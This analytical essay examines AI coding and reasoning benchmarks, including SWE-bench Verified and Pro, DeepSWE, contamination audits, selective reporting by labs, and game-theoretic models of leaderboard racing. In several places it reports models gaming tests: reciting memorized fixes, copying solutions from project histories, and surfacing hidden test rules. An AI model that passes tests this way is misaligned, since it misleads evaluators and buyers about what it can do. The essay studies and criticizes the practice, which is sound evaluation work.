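The coding test SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. Many of the original tasks were faulty. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it released as a new test in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Labs soon reported scores on the new test in most launches.

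By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In about 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't, and in about 26 they checked for functions it didn't mention. One task could be passed only by a fix containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description.

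OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, which is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as its earlier estimate of the error rate. If none of the 82 could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would have been 83.6%, not far above the record at the time.

Yet Anthropic's Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, according to R&D World. That is about 478 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82. Some of those tasks may have been hard but fair, and a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. The model may also have memorized the answers.

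OpenAI had already found evidence of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly named the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. In some cases, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each recited the original fix or exact wording from the task. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI didn't report how many such tasks it found for each model, so the results show that all three had been exposed to some tasks, but not how much their exposure differed or how much it raised their scores.

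OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The same questioning had found less contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. CAIS also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random Pro tasks. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but its tests always supplied one, so a model could pass without building the feature. Another test expected the wrong answer because Pro's makers had copied the test from the project before someone fixed the bug.

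The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. More than half of that rise came before OpenAI's recommendation. GPT-5.2-Codex had already scored 56.4% in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025).

In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its coding index because some models had copied the solution from a project's change history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. The wide gaps between models on Pro apparently reflected more than differences in coding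 ability.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. If 200 of those tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks.

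| Who judged the tasks | Broken | Sound | Fewest passes on broken tasks | Possible score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | 73–100% |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 70–100% |

The ranges in the last column are wide because the top model may have passed anywhere from a few dozen of the broken tasks to all of them. Opus 4.8, with 69.2%, could have scored from 58% to 95% on the 531 sound tasks. Its 11-point deficit is far too large to be sampling error, but the audit doesn't show how much of it came from broken tasks. A model can also pass a broken task legitimately, since a lenient test accepts good work as well as bad.

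OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit Pro. GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's best model by more than 20 points on the benchmark, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction coincided with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But an outside auditor and Artificial Analysis had both found serious faults in Pro before OpenAI did.

### What replaced SWE-Bench Pro

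OpenAI did not recommend a successor to Pro, and no single test has replaced it in launch tables. In September, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierCode 1.1 and other tests. In November, Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 included FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 but no version of SWE-bench.

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a common replacement. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, makes the benchmark. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 53.3% to 50.9% on version 1.1's main set, and by 42.8% to 32.4% on version 2.0 in Anthropic's table. The new version seems to separate these two models better, although the settings may also have differed.

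Like Artificial Analysis index scores, FrontierCode scores are not comparable across versions. Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and 53.5% on version 1.1 in OpenAI's September table.

DeepSWE has a different weakness, which is that version 1.1 has only 113 tasks (Zeeb, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*). A score of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points, so two separately tested models must differ by about 11 points to be reliably separated, or about 8 if Wang's rule for item-by-item comparison holds. The six models in OpenAI's table ranged from 67.4% to 74.1%, so one attempt per task would not reliably separate the first from the last.

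### Signs that a benchmark no longer separates models

The easiest check is whether the gap between two models' scores exceeds the sampling error. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The two may be equally good at coding, or the test may be too coarse to detect a difference. A buyer could find out by trying both on harder work of the same kind.

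Another bad sign is a model passing items it shouldn't be able to pass. GPT-5.2's 31 solutions to nearly impossible tasks were a better warning than its overall score, which looked plausible. Evaluators could watch for this by leaving a few impossible items in a test.

A further warning sign is a ranking that changes sharply when an evaluator substitutes another test of the same skill, as with GPT-5.5 on Pro. A large effect from the harness is also a warning sign. Scores on Verified rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, so the old results had partly reflected the harness. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A benchmark's disappearance from launch tables is weaker evidence, because labs also drop tests their models do badly on.

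A benchmark that can't rank the leaders may still separate them from much weaker models. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on Verified, about 36 points below Mythos 5. The 82 flawed tasks can account for at most 16 of those points, and the remaining 20 are far more than sampling error would produce. The two models used different harnesses, and Mythos 5 may also have seen more of the answers to the sound tasks, but the smaller model is very probably worse at fixing software. Verified can therefore still help a buyer choose between a cheap model and a leading one.

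A benchmark fails across the whole field when its scores have almost no relation to capability at any level, as happened with the Texas mathematics test whose scores didn't show which schools were better. Saturation and sampling error rarely cause this, because they mostly blur differences between close rivals. Unequal exposure can cause it if weak models have seen many of the answers and strong ones have not. An evaluator who checks only the top five models can't tell whether a benchmark has failed across the whole field or only between close rivals. Telling these apart requires an audit test given to weak models as well as strong ones.

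## How large is the inflation, and what do scores still tell us?

Several research groups have given AI models audit tests like the ones Koretz and colleagues used in schools, which replace familiar questions with fresh ones. Others have looked for leaked answers, compared the benchmarks labs report with those they don't, or rerun a lab's own tests.

### Familiar tests and fresh ones

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school math problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced a new set, GSM1k, to test whether models had overfitted to GSM8K. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower, and some model families did worse on them at almost every model size. The gap tended to be wider for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems, which suggests that one cause was problems that had leaked into training data.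 But the leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and even the worst-affected families could solve many problems they had never seen.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested whether leaked questions change the ranking of models. It compared how 47 public models did on questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that has memorized a question should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

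The method can detect leaks. Xiao and Cheng also applied it to small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models' advantage on the original wording over paraphrases was about 19 points larger than that of the same models without the training. One of the trained models fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when paraphrases replaced the original questions.

Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaked test questions raise models' scores without changing their ranking much. Their evidence supports the claim about ranking better than the claim about scores. They compared each public model with an older Llama 2 model that they assumed had not seen the questions, and the median difference was zero. Either most of the models had memorized little, or they had all seen the same questions as Llama 2. The comparison would also miss training on the test task, since practice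 on similar questions helps a model as much with a paraphrased question as with the original. The 47 models are several generations old.

The newest comparison tests current coding agents on MaxxBench, published in October 2026, which takes 89 tasks from the coding test DeepSWE and changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the changed one, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

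With 89 tasks, each drop has a standard error of up to 7 points, so both drops are probably real but could be much smaller or larger than measured. The altered tasks may also be harder than the originals. To find out, someone would have to run a model that had certainly never seen DeepSWE. Kimi still led DeepSeek on the altered tasks, by 5.5 points instead of 8.

A fresh test can mislead if it isn't equivalent to the old one. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier, possibly contaminated tests. That may explain part of the gap, but a small model can also be decent at short tasks and hopeless at long ones, so the 39-point difference is not a reliable measure of inflation.

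Qin and colleagues also checked whether Kimi K3.1 Pro's output contained rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When prompted to list its instructions, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the task doesn't mention. A musician might guess those ranges, so this case alone proves little. However, an AI judge found unexplained rules of this kind in Kimi's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

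Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index. If Kimi passed all nine tasks only because it knew the hidden rules, its index score would be about 1.4 points too high. That is almost half of the three-point gap between Kimi and the best American model that *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported in October. In November, *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (VnExpress, 2026) reported that new tests by Artificial Analysis suggest Chinese open-weight models are weaker than previously estimated.

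### How many points a leak is worth

The clearest evidence of leaks comes from base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Qin and colleagues let four Chinese base models keep writing after answering a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the answers, and in one case copied a typo, "examble". It reproduced 96% of the coding test HumanEval and 80% of the math test GSM8K in this way.

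The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every item it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Developer | Reported average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's 16.6-point drop, which takes it from first to last, doesn't measure how much leaks inflated its average, because it would have got many of the leaked items right anyway. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91% to 17% under this rule. Those figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked problems correctly and about 86% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak accounts for about 5 of the 74 points lost. The real figure could be higher, because ERNIE may also have trained on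 some of the other problems without reciting them.

American models have also seen test questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed a hidden answer option more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how many points exposure adds to their scores.

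*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), an audit of older models, classified 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions as contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject. That seems high for a strong model, because a model that would have answered 85% of the leaked questions correctly without the leak could gain at most 0.138 × 15, or about 2 points, overall.

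### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for inflation without writing any new tests. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 4 and the model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty, it scores 88%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. It estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

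To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues split 19 benchmarks created since 2024 into two groups. At least one of eight major labs had published a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, and none had published a score on the ten in the second. If labs inflate the scores they publish, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, by an average of 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress.

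The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance would produce a gap that large. On average it did so 22% of the time, though the figure depended on which benchmark they used to put the two groups on a common scale. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

This result falls far short of showing that there was no inflation. The paper gives no standard error for the gap, but a p-value of 0.22 implies one of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting inflation, the true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test could easily have missed inflation larger than the difference between first and tenth place.

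The method also cannot detect inflation that every lab shares, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. If all models gained ten points on a benchmark, that benchmark would just look easier. The two groups of benchmarks also differ in content. The unreported group includes a video game and a test of recognising where photographs were taken, while the reported group leans towards mathematics and coding. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the data, funded the work and employs two of its authors.

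The data end at around GPT-5.1, so the result does not cover 2026 models. Epoch AI now applies the method to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and its *Models* lists index scores for releases up to September 2026. Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated the gaming test, which would have more statistical power with the extra data.

### When outsiders rerun a lab's test

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 the following April and found that it solved about 10%. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep OpenAI's funding of the benchmark secret until o3's release. They argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking.

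The gap is too large to be luck, but differences between the two tests are a more likely explanation than leaked problems. OpenAI used a different version of o3 and much more compute, and Epoch AI used a later, larger set of problems. If o3 had memorized answers, the released model would probably have retained many of them and scored higher on Epoch AI's test. A customer who expected 25% from the product would still have been disappointed. And because OpenAI and Epoch AI had hidden the funding, outsiders had good reason to suspect something worse.

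The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models in more detail. CAISI (2026) found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of tests, fixed in advance, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was by then eight months old. CAISI also reran GPQA Diamond and got the score DeepSeek had claimed. The six-month difference between the two comparisons is about the smallest effect that Ho and colleagues could have reliably detected, and they estimated an average over all labs.

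CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Z.ai, another Chinese lab, had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. But on PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 did much worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

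| Model | GPQA Diamond (public) | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Anthropic Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench, as we would expect if Z.ai had trained its model for the public test. But Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and loses to it by 17 on PortBench. Either Anthropic also prepared more for SWE-bench than OpenAI did, or GPT-5.5 is unusually good at translating programs. PortBench measures a somewhat different skill, so we can't use these results to distinguish inflation from specialisation.

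CAISI compared the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with its own, but neither report makes the same comparison for an American lab. Someone who reads only these reports could therefore conclude that selective reporting is a Chinese habit. Government testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic", according to Just Security.

Some gaps between a lab's score and an outside evaluator's have honest causes. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to its prompt, harness and token limit. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who didn't use that prompt might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating its scores.

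A fair check starts by rerunning the test with the lab's settings. If the rerun reproduces the score, any remaining gap comes from the conditions or the choice of tests. I would count a difference in conditions as overstatement only when the lab hides the settings or advertises a score that customers can't get. Even a successful rerun doesn't rule out inflation, because a model that has memorized the answers will also give them to a government tester.

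### Why benchmarks still agree

A model's score on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its score on another, which would not be true if gaming affected scores far more than capability did and each lab gamed different tests. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Combining many tests also cancels out some of the faults of each, so this number predicts METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62.

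The exceptions mostly look like specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the capability number predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on the photograph test, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which general capability and a second factor explain most of the variation. Burnham calls the second factor "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

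Scores on different tests still share a common factor, so a model that does well on many tests is very probably better than one that does badly on all of them. Scores are much less reliable for comparing the leading models. Suppose that test-specific gaming and luck have a standard deviation of 5 points on each test. Across several years of models, capability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, and two tests would then have a correlation of 400/425, or 0.94. Among this month's leading models, capability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the correlation would be 9/34, or 0.26.

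Agreement between tests can also come from preparation. Suppose some of the leading labs prepare harder than others for every well-known benchmark, which adds a shared component to scores, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between two tests rises from 0.26 to 0.50, but the share of the variation in scores that reflects capability falls from 26% to 18%, so each score is less useful to a buyer. Averaging more tests would remove the test-specific errors, but preparation would still account for 64% of the remaining variation. If every lab prepared equally, the correlations wouldn't change. Detecting shared preparation requires testing models on work that labs can't easily rehearse, such as the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

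### Where inflation looks large and where it looks small

Nationality is a poor guide to which labs inflate their scores most. The largest measured effects are in Chinese models, but when Qin and colleagues marked leaked items wrong, the base models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost only about 1.5 points or less, while Baidu's lost 16.6. There is less direct evidence of large inflation at the leading American labs, partly because fewer people have been able to look. The check on base models requires a model anyone can download, and these labs keep their best ones closed.

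The kind of test probably matters more. On old tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, leaks can be extensive and still add only a few points, because a strong model would have passed most of the items anyway. Coding agents have more room to gain. In coding-agent tests, small changes to familiar tasks lowered two models' scores by 13 and 16 points, and rankings shifted most between a public test and a private one.

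For someone choosing between models, the size of the gap between their scores matters most. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was 0.88 units above GPT-4o, more than twice the largest inflation their test was likely to miss, but only 0.14 units above o3. Public scores were good evidence that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, but a buyer deciding between GPT-5 and o3 would have needed to try both.

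## Why might competing labs spend too much on scores, and can test rules stop it?

A lab can win customers from a rival by spending money on benchmark scores, without giving them a better model. Over-investment is spending that affects who ranks first but adds less value than it costs. Each lab may have good reason to spend the money even if all labs would be better off with none of them doing so.

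### A race the labs would rather avoid

In the earlier example of two labs, a lab earned $10 million if buyers believed it was strong and $4 million if they believed it was weak. Suppose half of all labs are strong. If no lab reports scores, buyers can't tell the labs apart and pay each one the average, $7 million. If labs do report scores, a strong lab has to beat the baseline by enough points to deter weak labs from matching it, and each point costs the strong lab $100,000.

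| Profit in $ million | Strong lab | Weak lab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports scores | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 points separate the labs | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 points separate the labs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

A strong lab gains from the test when 20 points are enough to distinguish it from a weak one. Once practice ledgers have pushed the threshold up to 50, it would prefer to have no test. But it can't stop reporting its score, because buyers would then take it for a weak lab and pay it only $4 million.

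The labs' average revenue is $7 million in every row, so their average profit falls only because they spend more on scores. Buyers may benefit from that spending. If knowing which labs are strong saves buyers $3 million in bookkeeping errors per strong lab, a $2 million score is worth its cost, but a $5 million score is over-investment.

Labs can also waste money when they are equally good. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model labs that earn more the more often people prefer their models in head-to-head comparisons. In a simple case of their model, the odds that lab A beats lab B are

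(1 + A's spending) / (1 + B's spending),

with spending in millions of dollars. If winning every comparison would be worth $18 million, each lab spends $3.5 million in equilibrium and still wins only half the comparisons. Each makes $5.5 million, when it could have made $9 million if neither had spent anything. A lab that stopped spending alone would win 18% of the comparisons and make $3.3 million.

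Raman and colleagues assume that the spending improves real capability, which would give users better models. If it only raises scores, the labs have wasted all $7 million.

Some test preparation barely affects the ranking when everybody does it. van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, chose models' training settings by looking at their test scores, which textbooks forbid. This raised scores on two image tasks and three language tasks, often by less than other sources of noise, and left the ranking essentially unchanged. The experiments were small and tested a mild form of gaming, and labs have much stronger ways to raise a score.

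### A leaderboard as a game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask in *Leaderboard Incentives* whether such a race can reach a stable outcome. In their model, an evaluator announces the rules of a benchmark, and the labs then simultaneously choose how much effort to put into preparing for it. The labs know how capable every model is, but the evaluator does not. Each lab is rewarded only for its rank, and its own effort counts against that reward.

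There is some evidence that leaderboard rank matters commercially. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a correlation between rank and adoption, but good models would probably rank high and attract customers even if no buyer read the leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues assume that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. They also make three assumptions about scores. With equal preparation, a more capable model scores higher. Extra preparation never lowers a score, but its returns diminish and the score eventually levels off. The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. This last assumption is related to Spence's single-crossing condition.

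In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each lab has chosen a definite level of effort and none could gain by changing it. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking in such an equilibrium must be correct. If a weaker model ranked above a stronger one, the weaker model's lab must think the higher place is worth the extra effort. But by the third assumption, the stronger lab could reach the same score with no more extra effort than the weaker lab would save by falling back. The stronger lab would therefore want to overtake, so the labs would not be in equilibrium.

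They also prove that nobody prepares in such an equilibrium. The lab in last place gets the last-place reward whatever it does, so it spends nothing. The lab above it can then stay ahead without preparing, so it spends nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking. (This assumes that a tie goes to the more capable model.)

A ranking in which no lab prepares for the test is stable only if, for every model, overtaking the next one up costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. If it costs less for even one pair of neighbours, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. Checking neighbours is enough because, under these assumptions, jumping two places costs at least as much as the two single steps combined.

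For example, suppose that on the ledger test the strong lab's model scores 70% without preparation and the weak lab's scores 68%. First place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million. As before, an extra point costs the strong lab $100,000 and the weak lab $300,000. The weak lab can take first place, and gain $6 million, by spending just over $600,000. The strong lab then retakes the lead for a few thousand dollars, and the two keep overtaking each other until the strong lab reaches 88%. Passing that score would cost the weak lab more than $6 million, so it stops preparing. The strong lab then no longer needs its extra 18 points, so it stops too, and the weak lab can try for first place again.

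Unlike the buyers in the signaling example, these buyers look only at rank, so points beyond a safe lead are worth nothing.

### When overtaking pays

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.6 implies that labs keep trying to overtake each other when the next place up is worth a lot compared with the cost of reaching it. If rewards decline gently from rank to rank, labs have less reason to spend money on moving up. The paper's remark introducing the theorem says the opposite, that labs keep trying to overtake each other when rewards are "sufficiently flat". Labs compete hardest for first place if only the winner gets a reward, and for third place over fourth if buyers shortlist the top three models.

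In their abstract, Chen and colleagues also go further than their theorem, stating that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. That is true only where overtaking a rival costs less than it brings in, and they do not measure what a place on any real leaderboard is worth. Overtaking plausibly brings in more than it costs where models score close together, as they do on saturated tests and on very hard tests where every model does badly. Raman and colleagues find that the top of Arena's ranking has become increasingly crowded, which should make overtaking cheaper.

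The theorem covers only labs that settle on a definite level of effort. A lab can also choose its effort at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. In the ledger example, there is an equilibrium in which the weak lab does nothing 70% of the time and the strong lab does nothing 10% of the time. Otherwise, each aims for a score picked at random between 70% and 88%. Neither can do better on average, given what the other is doing. In this equilibrium, the weak lab comes first about one time in six, and the two labs together spend $1.8 million on average.

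Labs may still waste money in a pure-strategy equilibrium. Raman and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists when rewards change smoothly and the returns to investment diminish fast enough. In their setting there is no sharp cutoff, because a slightly better model wins slightly more comparisons. The two equal labs that spend $3.5 million each are in such an equilibrium. Real rewards probably combine both kinds, since a shortlist has a cutoff but usage can shift gradually between models.

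### Giving every model the same practice

Tune-before-test is a rule under which the evaluator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. This is like a school giving all its pupils the same cramming course just before an exam, so that those with private tutors have less of an advantage.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed fine-tuning all models on the same data before testing them. They argued that one family of models may otherwise look better than another only because its developer trained it more for the test task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (which equals 1 when two rankings are identical), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. On average, two benchmarks then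 put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

Chen and colleagues also argue that when the evaluator gives every model the same training, extra training by a developer helps less, because preparation has diminishing returns. They prove that the effort needed to overtake the next model never falls as the evaluator's training increases. With enough of that training, overtaking the next model takes more effort than the higher place is worth at every position in the ranking, so no lab has a reason to do extra training and the ranking is correct.

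They illustrate this with Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. They took several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, and treated size as a stand-in for capability. They trained each model further on Winogrande's practice questions, eight per step, and fitted a curve to its scores. Without any common training, 18 extra steps would be enough to change the ranking. After 500 common steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 5,890 more to match the 14-billion-parameter model's score of 91.0%. After 3,000 common steps, changing any part of the ranking would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about 3.1 million practice questions.

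The evaluator may need far fewer than 3,000 common steps. If moving up one place is worth as much to a lab as 1,000 steps of training, a rough formula in *Leaderboard Incentives* suggests that about four common steps would deter the lower-ranked lab from trying to overtake, even for the two models that are hardest to keep in order.

### Would it work on the leading models?

The figure of 384,668 steps comes from extending a fitted curve, and Chen and colleagues did not train a model for that long. The curve has the form

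log-odds of the adjusted score = α + β × log(1 + steps),

so a small error in the slope β makes a large difference to the number of steps. If β were 10% higher for the model that has to catch up, and nothing else changed, the figure would fall from 384,668 to about 117,000. That would still be a strong deterrent, but the exact number deserves little trust.

The models in the case study also differ a lot in size, so their capabilities are probably further apart than those of the leading labs' models. On HellaSwag, another test of common sense, no amount of extra training let a smaller Qwen model catch up with a larger one. Labs whose models are nearly equal can overtake each other with less extra training, and the evaluator would have to train the models more to prevent it. Chen and colleagues tried nine benchmarks and report that their assumptions largely held, with "a few anomalies".

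Many tests of current models have no practice set, so the evaluator has to find training data elsewhere. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source. If the choice of data helped some models more than others, labs could start arguing about the practice set as they now do about the harness.

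Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no practice set. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each of the test's other questions many times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so this step doesn't use the answer key. The choice of first question changed accuracy by less than one point. When they trained models on only half of a test, scores were nearly the same on both halves, so the models had apparently not just adapted to particular questions.

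Access is a harder problem, because both methods change the model's parameters, which the leading labs keep secret. A lab could do the training itself under the evaluator's instructions, but the evaluator would have to trust it not to train harder than other labs. The evaluator also has to pay for training every model on every benchmark, which could be expensive for the largest models.

Even with full access, a score after tuning measures something different from an ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues say that their method shows what a model can achieve after adaptation, while direct testing remains useful for judging how it performs as delivered. Wang and Heckel found that models with low initial scores on a test of clinical decisions reached accuracy comparable to human doctors' after the extra training. That result would be useful to a hospital that plans to train a model on its own cases,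 but it could badly mislead one that plans to use the model as delivered.

Moritz Hardt, who told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks are broken but fixable, co-wrote the original proposal, the test on 61 models and the game-theoretic analysis. Results from Wang and Heckel, who work at a different university, support the basic idea that unequal practice distorts comparisons. But their experiments also use small open-weight models, so there is still no direct evidence of how the leading labs would respond to tune-before-test.

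### Which items should count most?

A benchmark's designer also decides how much each item counts, and most simply take the average. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt a standard economic model of how to pay a worker who has several tasks. The designer sets a weight for each item, which determines how much the lab gains from raising its score on that item, and the lab then decides where to put its effort. If there is only one item, the best weight is

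x × w / (x + r × s).

Here w is the value to society of one more point on the item, and x is how strongly the lab's score responds to incentives, which is greater when effort is easy and effective. The variance s measures how much luck affects the score, and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. The best weight is w if luck plays no part, but it should be lower if the score is noisy, because a heavy weight then exposes the lab to a lot of risk for little extra improvement.

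Suppose w is 10, x is 4, r is 2 and s is 3. The best weight is then 40/10, or 4. At that weight, the lab raises its score by 16 points, which is worth 160 to society. Subtracting 32 for the lab's effort and 48 for the risk it bears leaves a net gain of 80. If the designer set the weight at 10, the full social value of a point, the lab would gain 40 points, worth 400. Subtracting 200 for effort and 300 for risk would leave a net loss of 100, so society would be better off without the benchmark, even though every point was a real improvement.

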